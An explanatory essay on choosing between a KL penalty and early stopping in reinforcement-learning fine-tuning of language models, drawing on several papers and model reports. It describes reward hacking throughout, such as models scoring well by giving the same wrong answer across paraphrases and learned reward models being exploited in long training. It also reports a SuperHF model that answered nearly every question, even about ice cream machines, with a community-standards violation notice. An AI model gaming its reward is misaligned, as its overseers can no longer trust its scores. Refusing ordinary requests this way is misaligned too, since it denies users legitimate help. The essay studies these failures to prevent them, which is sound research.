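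## When is an explicit penalty worth using instead of stopping early?

If a penalised run and a stopped run reach the same gold reward, the choice between them depends on what each requires and on any other benefits the penalty has for the policy. Early stopping requires a trustworthy measure of quality during the run. A penalised run settles by itself, so a developer can leave it unattended, but β determines where it settles.

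### Choosing β takes the same measurements

Proxy reward can't guide the choice of β, because a weaker penalty usually allows more of it. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains models to answer questions from retrieved documents and rewards them more when their answers agree across paraphrases of a question. A model could therefore score well by giving the same wrong answer every time. When the training data include correct answers, the team also rewards accuracy and finds that β = 0 is enough. Without correct answers, they recommend starting at β = 0.05 and choosing the final value by accuracy on a small held-out set, as judged by a language model. They advise against choosing it by training reward, which rises steadily as β falls.

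A developer with such a held-out set could use it to choose a checkpoint instead. The paper's warning signs of collapse would also work as stopping signals. They include answers that agree more in wording while judged accuracy falls, answers that become shorter or less varied, and a rapidly growing KL.

The best β also changes from one project to the next. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a search over six values from 0 to 0.2 for two of its models, and lists coefficients from 0.005 to 0.1 for its four models. The researchers also retuned β each time they changed the number of training epochs for the reward model.

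A KL threshold for early stopping doesn't always transfer between training setups either. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, gold reward peaked at a much higher KL under GRPO than under PPO, with the same proxy reward model. Measuring gold reward during the run avoids this problem, but the measurements cost money.

### Compute and memory

A search over β can waste far more training than early stopping does. Six runs of 2,000 steps take 12,000 steps, and the developer discards five of the six policies. A single run with early stopping takes at most 2,000 steps and wastes only those after the best checkpoint. If the run stops after four evaluations without improvement, and evaluations come every 50 steps, it wastes about 200 steps.

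The penalty takes less work to use when a developer already knows a good β from a similar project, because one run is then enough and it needs a gold measurement only at the end. That run takes more steps, though, because the penalty slows the policy as it nears the point where it settles.

The penalty also requires the reference policy's probability for every sampled token, which means an extra pass through a second model whose weights normally stay in memory throughout training. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reference takes up 14 gigabytes. The policy takes up more, because training it also requires storing gradients and the optimiser's running averages. With low-rank adaptation, the developer doesn't need a second copy, since switching off the trained correction recovers the initial policy. A stopping rule based on KL needs the reference only at evaluations, and one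 based on gold reward doesn't need it at all.

### Stopping on the wrong signal

*Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a made-up example to show how much harm a poor stopping signal can do. Its method trains a language model to use tools over several turns of a conversation, but updates the model on only one selected response. The method computes the training signal as if the model's other responses stayed the same, but they can change because all responses depend on the same parameters.

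In the example, a single number m measures how far training has moved the model. The training signal and the true reward are

training signal = 1 − exp(−m)

true reward = 1 − exp(−m) − c × m,

where c is the harm that each unit of movement does elsewhere. With c = 0.15, true reward peaks at step 10 and then falls, while the training signal keeps rising. The stopping rule has a patience of four evaluations, each with some random noise. The table shows averages over 400 simulated runs for the two stopping rules.

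| Policy kept | Step | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 0.040 | 0.565 |
| Stopping on true reward | 9.2 | 0.036 | 0.560 |
| Stopping on the training signal | 19.0 | 0.064 | 0.547 |
| No stopping | 60 | 0.135 | 0.449 |

Stopping on the wrong signal does only 0.013 worse than stopping on the right one, and it avoids most of the loss from training to step 60. This works because the training signal flattens out. It reaches 0.847 by step 10 but gains only 0.122 over the next 50 steps, so noise soon makes progress appear to have ended. The rule would not trigger if a reward model's score kept climbing steeply.

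The result also depends on c, which can't be inferred from the training signal. With c = 0.45, true reward would peak at 0.19 by step 2. The rule based on the training signal would still stop around step 19, when true reward would be about −0.17, below the starting value of 0.

A KL penalty has the same problem. Under the example's formulas, β would need to be about 3.5 for training to settle at the true peak when c = 0.15, and about 25 when c = 0.45. A developer who used β = 3.5 in the second case would end with a true reward of about 0, which is better than stopping at step 19 but gains none of the available improvement. Chen and colleagues chose the linear cost for illustration and did not fit it to data, so these numbers don't predict how much reward would be lost in real training.

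Real training runs confirm that different signals can favour different checkpoints. Nemotron-Super-120B, a large NVIDIA model, was trained to handle requests for which a needed tool is temporarily missing. Its accuracy on held-out examples from the training task peaked at step 35, but its score on a separate public benchmark peaked at step 15. Each benchmark score came from a single evaluation, so the exact position of the benchmark peak is uncertain. Even held-out data can lead a developer to train too long if the data resemble the training task more closely than they resemble the intended use.

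### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that needs an advance limit on how much the proxy and true rewards can differ, rather than gold measurements during training. They work with Markov decision processes, which are environments with a set of situations, a set of actions and fixed probabilities for what happens next.

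The rule uses a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much they disagree. When θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

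The achievable occupancy measures form a region with flat faces. Steepest ascent, which moves in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest, first follows the proxy's direction. True reward also rises along this stretch if θ is below 90 degrees. When the path hits a face, it turns to follow that face. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, and eventually it may start to lower true reward.

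If the current direction makes an angle φ with the proxy's, true reward can fall only when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. Nobody has to measure φ directly, because the proxy reward gained per unit of distance is proportional to its cosine. The rule is therefore to stop when

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy reward vector.

With θ = 30 degrees, training stops once proxy reward rises at less than half its maximum possible rate. Under steepest ascent, this rate never rises again once it falls, so the rule selects the policy on the path with the highest guaranteed true reward for that θ. The guarantee fails if the developer sets θ too low, but setting it too high only stops training sooner.

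The experiments used only small decision processes, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares and random environments with at most 512 situations. Without the stopping rule, true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of experiments. With it, true reward never fell in any test. But stopping early often gave up reward that further training would have gained:

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median lost |
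|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

These losses are large because the rule guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle θ, while most of those rewards would have kept rising. For runs where true reward did fall, a fitted line suggests that stopping neither helped nor hurt when the fall was about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies, though the line explained only 23% of the variation. The rule therefore makes most sense where any decline would be very harmful.

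The early-stopping experiments also resembled a search over β. In one of their two versions, Karwowski and colleagues computed the best policy for each of a series of entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for acting more randomly. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses uniformly among all actions, so the stopping rule selected a penalty strength. Neither version used checkpoints saved from a training run. A developer could in principle use the rule either to choose a penalty strength or to decide when to stop training.

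Applying the rule to a language model would be much harder. The occupancy measure of a model that gives one response per prompt has an entry for every possible response, and the length of the reward vector depends on all of them. The paper suggests estimating occupancies from samples, which could take a lot of computation and be noisy, and estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. The rule would then still need gold measurements, but before training instead of during it.

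### Stability, variety and other abilities

Some developers use a penalty to keep training stable. *SuperHF* (2023) reports the average reward at the end of RLHF runs with ten values of the penalty coefficient β. It was −2.86 with no penalty, −2.77 at β = 0.1, −1.85 at 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. The paper attributes the low rewards under weak penalties to unstable training. If that is right, the penalty did more than limit the model's distance from its starting point. However, all the runs used the other hyperparameters from the best penalised run, which favours that run's β. An earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate might have given a higher reward without a penalty.

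A KL penalty can stabilize training without measuring distance from the initial policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to reason in fewer tokens, and it adds a KL penalty because a policy that changes too fast can learn to end its responses early and forget how to reason. The penalty's reference policy is reset regularly, which lets the trained policy keep moving away from its starting point, so the penalty can't replace early stopping.

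A penalty might also preserve variety, but so might stopping sooner. Without a KL penalty, SuperHF's training method produced a model that answered a question about how ice cream machines work with a notice that the user had violated community standards. It gave nearly the same notice to almost every test question designed to provoke harmful answers. Either a penalty or stopping sooner would have discouraged such a large shift towards one response. In the idealised setting, the two preserve the same variety, though there are no entropy figures from the 2022 runs to check this.

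The best practical reason to use a penalty is to protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. OpenAI's InstructGPT project also mixed some of the original pretraining text into PPO training as a second safeguard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that developers still had to tune the KL coefficient with this mixture, so replaying old data didn't replace the penalty. However, the evidence was human ratings of how well the model followed instructions, not a measure of forgetting.

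*APO* (2025) has more direct evidence about forgetting, from a model that reasons about text and images. Without a KL penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, for most of training. Its score later declined, while the penalised model's kept rising. The penalised model also did better throughout on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes both differences to the unpenalised model forgetting earlier knowledge.

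These results favour early stopping if only reasoning matters, because the unpenalised model gained more before it declined, but they favour the penalty for a general assistant. However, the unpenalised model had presumably moved further from the starting model by any given step, and an earlier checkpoint would have forgotten less. A fair test would compare general ability at equal reasoning scores or equal KL.

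Early stopping can also protect abilities that the training doesn't target, if the developer measures them. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, a Gemma model kept improving on its training task while its overall benchmark score stayed near 60% from step 25 to step 45. Between steps 30 and 45, its scores in two categories that the training didn't target fell from 72% to 68% and from 61% to 53%. Stopping at step 30 would have avoided those losses without lowering the overall score, but a developer who measured only the training task would have continued because the model was still improving on it.

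### How developers train reasoning models

Training for mathematics and programming often uses rule-based rewards, which check the final answer or run the code against tests. A strong penalty can do more harm than good with these rewards, as it did for the smaller model on GSM8K.

Published comparisons mostly support a weak penalty or none for this kind of training. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with standard GRPO and no KL penalty, which raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.5% to 54.0%. Adding the penalty made relatively little difference with any of the algorithms tested. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that β = 0.0001 worked better than 0.001.

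The latter paper also gives some idea of how much early stopping matters in reasoning training. It reports the last and best scores on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. For two standard algorithms, the best checkpoint beat the last by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Even these small gains are probably overestimates, because picking the best of many noisy scores on the test itself favours checkpoints that scored well by luck.

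The developers of two model families from 2025, GLM-4.5 from Z.ai and Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI, omitted the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they did so because the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. The paper cites the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues for the second reason. It also describes omitting the penalty as riskier when the reward comes from a learned model or a language model acting as judge.

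DeepSeek kept a weak KL penalty when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek set the penalty coefficient β to 0.001 and reset the reference to the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty couldn't hold the policy near its starting point.

Even between resets, the constraint was weak. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by one point. With β = 0.001, the penalty would let the worse response's probability fall to about 0.0005 or less. Clipping was also very loose in the first reinforcement learning stage of the later model, DeepSeek-R1, with a parameter of 10 compared with 0.2 in the 2022 experiment. The developers report that a lower value removed the training signal for many tokens, while a higher one could make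 training unstable.

Learned rewards require more caution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes a KL penalty as a typical part of RLHF. DeepSeek's developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found these models vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more compute and complicated the process.

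DeepSeek-R1's developers did need learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, which are hard to check by rule. They trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, keeping preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall to reduce the incentive to write longer answers. The second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, but they used preference rewards only in the last 400 because they found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. This stage kept most of the first stage's settings, apparently including the weak KL penalty, but the developers relied on the short training period to limit exploitation of the learned rewards.
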